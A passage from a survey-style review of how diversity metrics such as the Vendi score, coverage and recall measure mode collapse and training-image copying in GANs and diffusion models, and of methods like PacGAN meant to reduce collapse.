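With a tenth of the data, the Vendi score fell by 88 per cent while coverage hardly changed, so reporting only coverage would have hidden almost all of the loss of diversity.

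Farnia and colleagues suggest that limited training data cause part of the diversity gap between generated and real images. They prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as a sample grows, so a finite training set tends to look less diverse than the distribution it came from. This effect alone cannot explain the last row. They compute the score on at most 20,000 images, and 20,000 random draws from 100,000 training images would include about 18,000 different ones, so a generator that only reproduced random training images would have scored close to the real data. StyleGAN-XL's output was far less varied than its training images, so something in the training must have reduced the variety further. One possible cause is that discriminators overfit small datasets, as Thanh-Tung and colleagues describe.

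In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar shortfall, mainly in diffusion models. They matched each generated image to the most similar training image, counted the training images that were matched, and used that count to estimate what fraction would be matched with unlimited sampling. No leading model they tested exceeded 77 per cent of the diversity of its training data. They corrected for a weakness in the image features, because even real images matched fewer training images than they should.

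### Copying and what the scores miss

These measures either give copying a high score or fail to detect it. A generator that replays every training image equally often would get a perfect score on Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, and a Vendi score close to that of real data if the training set is large. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* shows that a generator can get perfect recall even by storing only two images, if they are the two training images farthest apart. With k = 1, the ball around each image extends to the other, so it contains the whole training set.

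Diffusion models are generally less prone to mode collapse than GANs, but they can copy training images. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes prompts, linked to memorized training images, for which different random seeds give almost the same picture. It detects these prompts by averaging the similarity over all pairs of images generated from the same prompt. A diffusion model can therefore produce varied images overall but repeat itself on particular prompts, and this repetition would barely affect a score for the whole distribution. Marion and Wu's small diffusion models also went from generating new images to copying training images without any clear change in FID.

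Arora and Zhang left open how to change the GAN objective to prevent collapse. One approach is to let the discriminator compare images with each other. PacGAN's discriminator receives several images at once, and in Huang and colleagues' comparison PacGAN captured 992 of the 1,000 StackedMNIST modes. Farnia and colleagues added a penalty on the similarity between pairs of generated points. In a toy problem with ten clusters in the plane, the penalty raised an ordinary GAN's coverage from 0.49 to 0.78.

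These studies leave unclear how the newest GANs would do on the 2017 tests. Huang and colleagues report mode counts and recall for R3GAN, but their main experiments don't include a search for near-duplicates or copied training images. Farnia and colleagues compared models from 2018 to 2023, so their comparison includes neither R3GAN nor recent one-step generators such as ROAD. None of these studies repeats the discriminator-size experiment on a modern GAN, or trains a GAN and a diffusion model on the same images and checks both for copies in the same way.
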